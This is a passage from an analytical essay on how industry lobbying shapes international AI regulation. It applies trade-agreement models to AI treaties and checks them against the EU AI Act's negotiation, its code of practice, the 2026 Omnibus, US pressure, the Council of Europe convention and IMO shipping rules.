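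Each government loosens the training rule regardless of what the other does. When both loosen it, the gains and losses to producers cancel out, and each country is left with the harm to its public. Both governments and both publics do better if the governments agree to keep the rule strict. But each government would still gain 3 by secretly breaking the agreement while the other kept to it, so the agreement needs a way to check compliance.

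Now suppose only one country has producers. Its loose training rule still gives them 2 and harms its own public by 1, but it also harms the other country by x. The producing country's government values the loose rule at 4 − 1 = 3, so it will tighten the rule only if the other country pays it at least 3. The other country will pay no more than x, so they can make a deal if x exceeds 3, although tightening would benefit the two countries together once x exceeds 1.

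If x is 2, the loose rule survives and the two countries together are worse off by 1. Negotiation includes the harmed country, but no foreign industry opposes the lobby. The harm needed for a deal is 1 + 2γ, so a higher γ makes the problem worse.

*Exchanging tariffs with rules in trade agreements* describes how a country with a large market can offer access to it, instead of money, in exchange for changes in another country's regulation. The European Union might offer such access to a country that hosts AI developers, but it would be using up a bargaining advantage to get a rule that the host's own public also needs.

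### From factories to AI models

In a 2019 draft of *Are Trade Agreements Good for You?*, Maggi and Ossa drew their main contrast between "consumption-side" and "production-side" policies. They did not study AI, so applying their results to it is an inference. A required test before a model goes on sale is a consumption-side policy, while a limit on the computing power used for training or a security rule for data centres is a production-side one.

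If the model applies to AI and lobbying is strong, a treaty on release rules would be weaker than the rules countries set for themselves, while a treaty on training or compute would be stricter. A treaty on both might tighten compute limits and relax release tests. That would be a good bargain if most of the danger came from developers training powerful models and using them internally, but a bad one if most of it came from what customers did with them.

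Some AI rules fit neither category. A country could ban the sale of any model whose developer exceeded a compute limit, even if the training took place abroad. Maggi and Ossa mention such rules, for example bans on goods made with child labour, but leave them out of their economic model. Such a rule applies to every seller, so it can't give home producers an advantage over foreign ones in the same market. Companies that exceeded the limit would have reason to oppose it together.

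Chip makers such as Nvidia complicate the prediction further, because a compute limit in any country reduces their sales. American developers might welcome a limit on Chinese training, and Chinese developers a limit on American training, but Nvidia would prefer neither. Maggi and Ossa expect suppliers and their customers to lobby on opposite sides of rules about goods used in production, which could weaken the lobbies overall. With compute, though, suppliers and many of their customers may both want looser limits at home, and only the suppliers have reason to want them everywhere. Developers' lobbying for limits on foreign rivals would therefore not necessarily outweigh chip makers' lobbying against limits in every country.

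The distinction between the two kinds of standard also helps officials check an argument that companies often make. A developer may argue that domestic limits on training would let China win the AI race. If that is its real objection, it should be more willing to accept a treaty that limits Chinese developers equally. It might still refuse because it doubts that anyone can verify China's compliance, so officials should ask what verification would satisfy it. A company that rejects every form of verification probably objects to the limit itself.

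### Where AI departs from the model

#### A few powerful countries

The model assumes many small countries, whereas in AI only the United States, China and a few others matter. Maggi and Ossa expect large countries to set looser product standards even without an agreement, because a large country can raise the world price and so help its own producers. An agreement would therefore do less additional damage.

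The release rule shows why. A government acting alone loosens the rule if 1 + γ exceeds 3, while governments negotiating jointly loosen it if 2(1 + γ) exceeds 3. Negotiation therefore causes the harm when γ is between 0.5 and 2. Above 2, both governments would have loosened the rule anyway. But this example allows only two settings, strict or loose, whereas real governments can usually loosen a rule further.

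The online appendix to Maggi and Ossa's *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* repeats the analysis for a limited number of countries that can each move world prices. Agreements on product standards still reduce welfare if lobbying is strong enough. Agreements on process standards still improve welfare under strong lobbying, as long as the countries' lobbies are not too different in strength and their producers respond to prices in similar ways.

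That condition is a serious problem for AI because the industry is so unevenly spread. Suppose loosening the training rule lets American producers take 3 from the other country's producers, who can take only 1 from the Americans when their own rule is loosened. Each public still loses 1 from its own country's loose rule. If both countries loosen, American producers gain 2 overall, and the US government, which counts its industry's profits double, values the result at 4 − 1 = 3. The other government, counting the same way, values it at −4 − 1 = −5. They can agree on strict rules only if the other country pays the United States between 3 and 5. Without a payment, the US government would refuse, even though its industry's gain comes entirely at the expense of other producers.

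Powerful industries might also use a treaty to restrict weaker ones. Maggi and Ossa's proofs for unequal countries allow for the possibility that countries with strong lobbies pressure those with weak lobbies into adopting tight process standards. A compute treaty could likewise set strict limits for countries just starting to build data centres, while the leading countries negotiate generous limits for themselves. Total harm might fall, but one country's industry would gain influence over other countries' rules.

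#### A few large companies

The model assumes perfect competition, with so many producers that none can affect prices. AI has only a few leading developers, and if they wanted a barrier against smaller rivals, those in several countries could lobby together for stricter release tests. This would still be co-lobbying, but it would push the rule in the opposite direction from the model's. The public might gain safety but lose competition, and the model can't be used to weigh one against the other.

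Maggi and Ossa's model also leaves out the fixed cost of making different versions of a product for different countries, and they warn that including it could change their conclusions in major ways. Maggi and Mrázová (2024) included this cost in *Harmonization...What Else?*, along with differences in the rules countries want. They found "only limited support" for the popular criticism that corporate lobbying leads to harmful uniform standards. Countries may adopt the same standard without any agreement, and an agreement may even be useful for keeping their rules different.

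AI companies, too, might want governments to agree on one release rule mainly so they don't have to train a separate model for one market, and might care less about how strict the rule is. Co-lobbying would then be less dangerous than the lobbying model implies, though companies would presumably still prefer a loose shared rule to a strict one.

#### Harm that crosses borders

In the model, a car pollutes the country where people drive it, and a factory pollutes the country where it stands. But a dangerous AI model can do damage anywhere. For example, a cyberattack that uses it may start in a country with weak release rules and hit a hospital in another.

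Cross-border harm strengthens the case for a treaty. Suppose that loosening the release rule also harms the other country's public by 2. If both governments loosen, each now counts a net 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so they no longer make the harmful deal. In this example, any cross-border harm above 1 would prevent the deal, but only if governments include that harm in their calculations. If companies persuade governments that the harm is speculative, the governments will make the deal after all.

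There is less reason to fear a treaty on release rules when more of the harm falls outside the country. For example, rules on catastrophic misuse are better suited to international negotiation than rules on how a chatbot should handle complaints, where most of the harm falls on the country's own customers.

### Treaties that tie a government's hands

Maggi and Ossa also assume that lobbies have about the same influence on treaties as on national rules. They acknowledge that agreements would do more good if governments used them to resist lobbies at home. Maggi developed this idea with Andrés Rodríguez-Clare in *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (1998). In their theory, a government may sign a trade agreement because it knows it will otherwise give in to its own industries later.

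In a hypothetical example, a company can spend $2 billion on an AI training facility that will be profitable only under a loose safety rule. Once the facility exists, the loose rule would earn the company $3 billion and cost the public $5 billion. A government that gives company profits double weight would count this as a net gain of $1 billion ($6 billion − $5 billion) and loosen the rule.

Before construction, the company still has to pay for the facility, so its profit would be only $1 billion. For the government, loosening the rule would then yield 2 − 5, a loss of $3 billion, so it would rather promise to keep the rule strict. But the company knows that the government will change its mind once the facility is built, so it builds anyway. If a treaty made loosening the rule cost the government more than $1 billion, the company would believe the promise and would not build.

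Unlike countervailing lobbying, this works even if no other country has an AI industry. It could therefore help with the producing country that refuses to tighten its training rule, if that country's government wants to restrain itself. However, Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare found that a government prefers to stay free to protect lobbies if it can extract enough from them in return. A government that benefits from its closeness to AI companies would similarly have little interest in a treaty that ended that closeness.

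*A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (2007) also allows lobbies to influence the agreement itself. Companies can then seek exceptions before the treaty takes effect. They can also lobby for it to set a maximum standard instead of a minimum, which would stop later governments from strengthening their rules rather than from weakening them. An industry with unusual influence today would have good reason to support a maximum.

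### Negotiating abroad and at home

Signing a treaty is often not enough to bring it into force. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with foreign governments and must also win approval from legislators, interest groups and voters at home. He called the set of agreements that would get this approval a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

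Suppose one country's legislature would approve any treaty that set a deadline of 20 days or less for companies to report serious AI incidents. The legislature in the leading companies' home state would approve any deadline of 14 days or more. The negotiators can then settle on anything from 14 to 20 days. If lobbyists in the home state persuade enough legislators to reject anything below 18 days, only deadlines from 18 to 20 days remain. If they raise the minimum to 22 days, there is no treaty.

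The companies have changed the rule for both countries without persuading any foreign official. A negotiator from the home state may even find the lobbying useful, because "my legislature won't accept that" is a strong argument when true. In the United States, a treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A company that would lose an ordinary Senate vote might still be able to stop a treaty.

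Maggi and Ossa argue that lobbies that lose from an agreement would not prevent governments from joining it, because a government can threaten to sign without the lobbies' support and because the governments and lobbies, taken together, gain from the agreement. This is reasonable for a government that can act alone, but a president who needs the votes of 67 senators can't make the same threat. The model therefore probably underestimates the risk that lobbies would block an agreement on compute limits, where the industry with the largest lead has the most to lose.

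Negotiation can also weaken a domestic lobby. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that each government included people who already wanted the policy it agreed to but could not have got it adopted through domestic politics alone. A US official who wanted faster incident reporting could similarly present it as a condition for China accepting the same rule. This works only if some officials at home already want the stricter rule and the foreign government offers something that other domestic groups value.

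### When the public joins in

Lobbying over TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union, looked much more like co-lobbying than the old disputes over tariffs. *The Political Economy of Deep Integration* (Maggi and Ossa, 2021) discusses research by the political scientist Alasdair Young, who found that American and European business groups submitted joint proposals in industries including cars, chemicals, drugs and financial services. Almost no businesses opposed the negotiations, and business groups clashed with each other only in agriculture.

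Joint lobbying does not prove that companies want weaker protections. In the model, strong lobbies in every country may support an agreement that tightens process standards, since each benefits from stricter rules for its foreign rivals. Maggi and Ossa therefore reserve the term "harmful" for joint lobbying for looser standards. If American and European AI companies jointly proposed a treaty, the important question would be which rules it loosened and which it tightened. Maggi and Ossa also acknowledge that nobody has measured how much good or harm lobbying does in real agreements, so it is hard to tell whether any industry is above or below the model's thresholds.

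TTIP also provoked opposition that the model rules out. More than three million people in Europe signed an online campaign against it, and 90 European civil society organisations warned the EU's trade commissioner that regulatory cooperation could weaken existing protections. Young's explanation, which is similar to Olson's theory, is that most people had never cared enough about tariffs to justify the effort of organising, but they did care enough about food safety and environmental rules. The negotiations later stalled.

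Americans protested less. Young suggests that they had something to gain from TTIP, because a compromise might have raised some American standards towards stricter European ones, while Europeans could expect it only to lower theirs. An AI treaty could divide the public similarly. People in a country with strict release rules would have reason to resist a common standard, while people in a country with hardly any rules might welcome it.

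## Checking the prediction against European AI rules

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing example of binding AI rules made by many states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, and both the elected Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, had to approve it. Because the Act mostly sets rules for products sold in the EU, Maggi and Ossa's model implies that companies from different countries would lobby together to loosen it. They largely did, and the rules were weakened or delayed at almost every stage but never eliminated.

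### The 2023 fight over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament also wanted to place duties on the developers of foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that other companies can adapt to many uses. Its June 2023 position would have required these developers to deal with foreseeable risks and, for models that generate text or images, to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

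American companies took their objections directly to the negotiators. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes position papers that the campaign group obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed the copyright summaries. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions. The group counted 97 meetings on AI for senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations.

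European start-ups had close ties to their own governments. Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral, a French developer only a few months old. According to Fortune (2023), he led the company's lobbying. He had also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies objected to the Parliament's draft. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, a developer whose investors included SAP and Bosch.

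On November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed any rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies and says that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Nine days later, the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct for these models instead of rules in the Act.

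Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for roughly this, but they may not have caused it. Both governments wanted a domestic AI industry anyway, and a minister who hopes for a national champion may protect it without being asked. Italy had no comparable developer, so its position needs another explanation.

The three governments' plan would have helped American companies too. OpenAI would have had to follow rules for some uses of ChatGPT, but not for GPT-4 itself. So the start-ups and the American companies they competed with were lobbying for the same outcome. In February 2024, two months after the negotiators reached a deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the Parliament suspected that Mistral had been lobbying for American companies all along. The timing doesn't show that, since Mistral had its own good reasons to want lighter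 rules.

### What the compromise gave each side

France, Germany and Italy could not block the Act by themselves. In most Council votes, blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47%, so they needed only one more government. The Parliament could also reject the whole Act if it contained no rules for foundation models. The governments and the Parliament compromised in December 2023 after 36 hours of negotiation.

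The Act requires all developers of "general-purpose" models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission would later ask experts to write.

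France, Germany and Italy wanted a code instead of binding rules, but the code they got was backed by binding rules. The computing threshold helped Mistral and Aleph Alpha, because probably only a few American models exceeded it at the time. Microsoft got more of what it wanted on independent experts, since the Act doesn't require outsiders to test a model. Google, Microsoft and Meta failed to get the copyright summaries removed.

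Whether this counts as weakening depends on the starting point. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the negotiators "severely watered down" most of the binding duties. That is fair relative to the Parliament's draft. But the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for these models, so the final Act was stricter than the text that negotiations began with.

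### Drafting the code of practice

The Commission appointed thirteen experts in 2024 to draft the code, and about 1,000 people gave feedback. The number of participants from each group was a poor guide to the group's influence. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, but the developers had their own workshops with the experts, and nearly half of the organisations invited to these were American companies. Other participants were mostly limited to submitting questions in advance and voting on which ones the experts should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

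There was a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, because they know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. The code was also voluntary, so the Commission needed them to sign, and a code that OpenAI and Google refused to sign would have been close to useless. That gave each large developer a bargaining advantage that no civil society group had.

The drafts of the code contain some of the most direct evidence of influence in the Act's history. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. They also objected to having to check whether other companies' datasets respected copyright, and the third draft replaced that duty with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Both companies argued that the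 code would stifle innovation, the justification that Birhane and colleagues found most often in the news.

Since Google and Microsoft are both American, their shared wording shows that one country's companies coordinated, not that industries from different countries did. It also doesn't prove that the experts would otherwise have kept the second draft. But Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the Commission weakening the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

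The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is still not on this list. But the code also asks developers to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, with some exceptions, which restores part of what Microsoft had removed from the Act.

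According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show by other means that it complies.

### Technical standards

For high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or education, European standards bodies write technical standards that contain much of the detail of the rules. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A technical committee can therefore make a vague duty to manage risk either strict or easy to meet.

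One participant in writing the standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies had whole teams for this work and that consultants did not have to reveal their clients. A company might have one employee on a committee but six or seven consultants. The participant called the process "so captured" that the standards would not reflect the spirit of the Act.

This is a single anonymous account, which a campaign group published before the standards existed. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards, so the participant's claim that companies "pay to buy the votes" probably refers to the working groups. Still, the account describes the conditions in which Olson would expect companies to win. The work takes hours a week, few voters have heard of it, and confidentiality rules keep participants from discussing it in public.

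The standards were late, which gave companies a good argument for delaying the law. There is no sign that the companies delayed the standards on purpose.

### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal with requests from companies and trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which campaigns for federal preemption in Washington. The analysis came out before the Parliament and the Council changed the text, so the table adds what they adopted.

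| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and DigitalEurope: delay duties until at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | Delay high-risk duties by up to 16 months | Delay to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Dot Europe: stop registering systems in high-risk areas that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Accepted | Rejected |
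| Google: let developers of all AI use sensitive personal data to correct bias | Accepted | Allowed under a stricter test |
| Meta: pause the whole Act | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The registration duty matters because companies decide for themselves whether a system in a high-risk area is actually high-risk. Without a public record of those decisions, regulators would have trouble finding the wrong ones. PPC Land reports that the Parliament and the Council restored the duty. They also cut the proposed delay for labelling AI-generated content by two months, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, and banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and HaystackID dates the Council's approval to June 29, 2026.

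The delay was the industry's main success. Officially, the EU delayed the duties because late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance harder than expected (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). This is a good reason, and the EU might well have delayed them without any lobbying. But the Commission heard mostly from companies while it was drafting. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among 138 attendees at five of the Commission's workshops.

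The delay also weakened a possible argument for the earlier change to the code, that discrimination is better handled where companies use AI, for example in hiring, than in the development of a general-purpose model. The Omnibus postponed the rules for those uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict market access and fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before enforcement began, the evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small staff for checking claims by companies with thousands of engineers.

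The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about it. So the copyright summary requirement that Google, Microsoft and Meta tried to remove in 2023 was among the first rules the Commission acted on.

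*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These are early steps, and a company that lost the argument over a rule can still benefit if the Commission rarely punishes anyone for breaking it.

Having many members also gives less protection against capture when the rules are enforced. Passing the Act required a majority of governments and a majority in the Parliament, but the Commission alone decides whether to fine the developer of a general-purpose model. A company or foreign government that wants to stop a fine needs to persuade far fewer people.

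### What technology companies spend in Brussels

Companies and associations that lobby the EU declare their yearly budgets in a transparency register. The technology industry spends €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). The €151 million covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Most of them declare a range, so the groups counted the lowest value in each.

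LobbyControl's newer figure, from May 2026, is €73 million, about half the earlier one because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. Their combined lobbying budgets have risen by 58% since 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

Both figures cover all digital policy, including privacy, competition and social media, and nobody has separated out AI's share. The companies report their own budgets, with little checking. LobbyControl thought 16 of the 189 largest declarations across all industries were implausibly high, and it suspects that other companies report too little.

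Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* estimates that there are 890 full-time technology lobbyists, more than the Parliament's 720 members. It also reports that they had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025.

These numbers don't measure what the lobbying achieved, but they do count against the idea that a company loses access when it lobbies outside its home capital. The largest spenders are American companies, which can't vote in Europe or threaten a European politician with a super PAC but can afford to meet officials in Brussels as often as any European company can.

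### Pressure from Washington

American companies also have help from their own government, which has no vote in the EU. This began before President Trump's second term. In August 2023 the Biden administration sent European policymakers suggested edits to the AI Act. One edit would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent, not fully. This was close to Microsoft's request to remove independent experts.

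The pressure grew much stronger in 2025. In February Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter also urged the EU to pause the Act.

There is good evidence that companies wanted this kind of help. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said in February 2025 that the company would turn to Trump when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg asked US senators to push back against European digital laws. The letter about the code also repeated complaints that Meta and Google had made. But no published document shows a company asking for that letter or for a particular tariff threat. The administration also had its own reasons, since it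 opposes AI regulation at home and sees European fines as a way of taking money from Americans.

#### Why a tariff threat can work

A tariff threat affects officials much as a threat to leave does. If enforcing a rule against an American developer would be worth €2 billion to the European public but might provoke tariffs costing Europe €5 billion, the Commission is better off backing down if it thinks the chance of tariffs is above 40%. Unlike a threat to leave, a tariff threat can be credible even against a market-access rule.

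Tariffs would also fall on European companies that have nothing to do with AI. A German carmaker that sells to the United States would have reason to ask the German government to oppose a fine on an American AI developer. So a tariff threat can give a foreign company allies among industries in the host country, even when those industries gain nothing from weaker AI rules.

#### What the pressure has achieved

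The clearest results so far concern other digital laws. LobbyControl says that in March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. LobbyControl also criticizes talks set up by the Commission, which the group says would give the US government a say in how the Commission applies its technology rules in return for lower tariffs.

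In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the same law. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. So American pressure seems to have delayed a penalty but not prevented it. It also didn't stop AI Act enforcement from starting on August 2. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a harder test, because the US government treats leading AI developers as strategic assets.

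### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Every country that joins must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

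This choice was a compromise between governments that wanted the convention to cover companies fully and governments that wanted to limit it to the public sector. Press reports at the time described the United States, which took part without being a member, as the main advocate of the narrower version, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Much of the drafting happened in closed meetings, so it is hard to confirm who else supported the American position or whether any company asked for it. The result suited AI companies, but that alone doesn't show that they caused it.

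Under the convention, a government can choose to do very little about companies. Ukraine has already chosen "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU also made a declaration about companies when it ratified the convention, but it already regulates them through the AI Act.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including every member of the G7 group of large economies, but only one ratification, by the EU on May 15, 2026. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

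### Whether having many members helped

The EU's many members may have stopped any single national industry from removing the rules. The French government and a former minister supported Mistral, and the German government supported Aleph Alpha. Even together with Italy, France and Germany had to accept binding rules for general-purpose models. No single EU official could have given Mistral what it wanted, whereas in the United States Nvidia needed to persuade only the president to let it sell H200 chips to China.

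The other reading is that every additional institution gave companies another chance to weaken the rules. If a company has a one-in-three chance of weakening a rule at each of five stages, and nobody restores what it removes, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A large company can afford to take part in all five stages, while many civil society groups had only one or two people to track the code.

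The second reading fits the code of practice and the delay of the high-risk rules, but later stages sometimes reversed what companies had gained. The code brought back outside evaluation, and the Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty. Adding stages therefore helps the public when a later stage can reverse companies' gains and its decision-makers answer to voters or at least vote in public. It helps much less when the later stage is a closed technical committee.

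I think the first reading explains why the rules exist and the second explains much of their detail. American and European companies mostly pushed in the same direction, so dividing influence among more countries did little to cancel it. This matches Maggi and Ossa's prediction about who would lobby for what, but it doesn't confirm that joint product standards would be looser than national ones, as they also predicted, because nobody knows what rules the 27 countries would have written separately. France might have set no rules for Mistral, while the Netherlands or Spain might have been stricter than the EU.

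Another, simpler explanation for the EU's willingness to regulate is that it has few leading AI developers. A government has less reason to loosen rules when the profits go abroad, as with foreign-owned factories in Maggi and Ossa's model. France and Germany turned against the rules just as they acquired start-ups worth protecting. The United States and China have far more to protect, so the EU's record may make a body that included them look more resistant to industry than it would be.

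The two European bodies also make decisions differently. In the EU, a majority of governments can outvote a reluctant one and bind it to the resulting law. The Council of Europe's AI convention drew in governments from several continents, but it could not bind a country that declined to join. The Council kept the support of reluctant governments by letting each decide how far to regulate its own companies, so a government under pressure from its AI industry could sign the convention and change almost nothing at home.

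## Checking the prediction against treaty bodies in other industries

The European Union has few leading AI developers, so its experience is a poor guide to a body that included the companies' home states. Governments have much longer experience with treaties on shipping, seabed mining, tax, tobacco and the ozone layer. The United States would be the hardest country for any AI body to restrain, and its position differs across these treaties. It belongs to the shipping agency, stayed out of the seabed treaty, helped to negotiate the minimum tax but never adopted it, signed the tobacco treaty without ratifying it, and led the push to limit ozone-destroying chemicals.

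### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets safety and pollution rules for merchant ships. Greek, Japanese and Chinese owners control the largest fleets, but a ship doesn't have to fly its owner's flag. Owners can register ships in a country with an open registry, which accepts foreign ships for a fee and usually offers low taxes and light regulation. Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption group, found that five open registries (Liberia, Malta, Panama, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas) held 52% of the world's fleet.

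An owner can therefore change which government is responsible for a ship by re-registering it in another country. By the decision rule for exit, a seat-based rule would achieve very little. MARPOL, the IMO's main pollution treaty, deals with this by requiring members to give visiting ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than their own ships, so any ship that trades with members has to comply, whatever its flag.

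#### Company employees in government seats

IMO members can send anyone they like to its meetings. In July 2017, eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives on the environment committee worked for International Registries, the private company that runs the country's ship registry. In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas found that five of Brazil's delegates to the April 2018 meeting, which adopted the agency's first climate strategy, came from the mining company Vale. They also found ten people from DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, spread over the German and Norwegian delegations and the certifiers' own association. At closed climate talks in 2023, Switzerland's only representative was an executive of the Mediterranean Shipping Company, according to Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks*.

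These companies didn't need to lobby their governments at the meeting, because their employees were already sitting in the governments' seats. But their presence doesn't prove that they influenced the outcome. Psaraftis and Kontovas, who have taken part in IMO meetings, found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow the climate rules. They suspected that progress was slow because influence was fragmented, and noted that a country may oppose an efficiency standard because it doubts that ships that met it would be safe. They offer these conclusions as conjectures, based mainly on their own experience.

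*Inside the Blue Box* (Hendriksen, 2020) has better evidence of how influence works there. Hendriksen observed almost 300 hours of meetings between 2016 and 2018 and interviewed delegates. Companies changed the rules when they convinced government delegates with technical arguments, because the delegates saw their job as solving technical problems. When delegates considered a question political, they gave companies much less say. The talks on greenhouse gases brought in diplomats from the UN climate negotiations, who had fixed national positions and didn't regard companies as legitimate participants. In the last two weeks before the 2018 agreement, industry representatives rarely spoke.

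This agrees with Olson's view that an industry loses its advantage on prominent questions. It also means that a company can gain a lot by getting a question treated as technical. This does not show that delegates were wrong to accept the technical arguments, which may have improved some of the rules.

#### The carbon charge

In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 for the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit. They were due to adopt it in October. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported the framework. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and members voted for the proposal by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that China, India and Panama, which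 had voted for the framework in April, supported the adjournment, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

Adoption under MARPOL requires two thirds of the votes, so a third of the members could have blocked the framework anyway. The motion to adjourn let countries help the opponents without voting against a climate rule they had recently supported. The environmental group Seas At Risk notes that the same vote held up unrelated measures, including a new air pollution control zone in the North Atlantic.

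The shipping industry was divided. Large container carriers generally wanted global rules, while some of the biggest tanker companies had "grave concerns", according to *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members control over 80% of the merchant fleet, said it was disappointed by the delay. An American biofuels association had supported the framework because it would have created a market for its members' fuel.

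The strongest pressure for the adjournment came from governments, above all the United States and the oil exporters, so it was not simply a victory for shipowners. Oil companies stood to benefit, and Senator Rick Scott's office published a letter urging the administration to "apply trade leverage" against the framework, but the Trump administration opposes most climate rules and may have needed no persuading. The four steps for proving capture run into the same problem here as with the tariff threats in Brussels, because the companies' interests match their government's policy.

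The ship registries took a clearer position in April 2026. Liberian Registry's *Maritime Coalition Representing Half the World's Fleet Calls for Consensus* (2026) announced that the three largest open registries, those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, wanted the IMO to consider alternatives, as did dozens of shipping companies and associations. The three countries have about 40% of the world's tonnage. Under MARPOL, an adopted amendment still fails if countries with half the world's tonnage object. Three countries whose registries have shipowners as customers therefore hold most of the tonnage they need to block an amendment, although their combined population is only about ten million.

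Panama had voted for the framework a year earlier. It may have changed its mind to please its registry's customers, or because Washington was also pressuring it over the Panama Canal. By September 2026, observers thought at least two thirds of the members supported a central system for charging ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). In December the members postponed the decision again, to 2027. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Tuvalu's transport minister blamed "petrostates and oil companies" and said his country might go to the International Court of Justice.

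### Seabed mining

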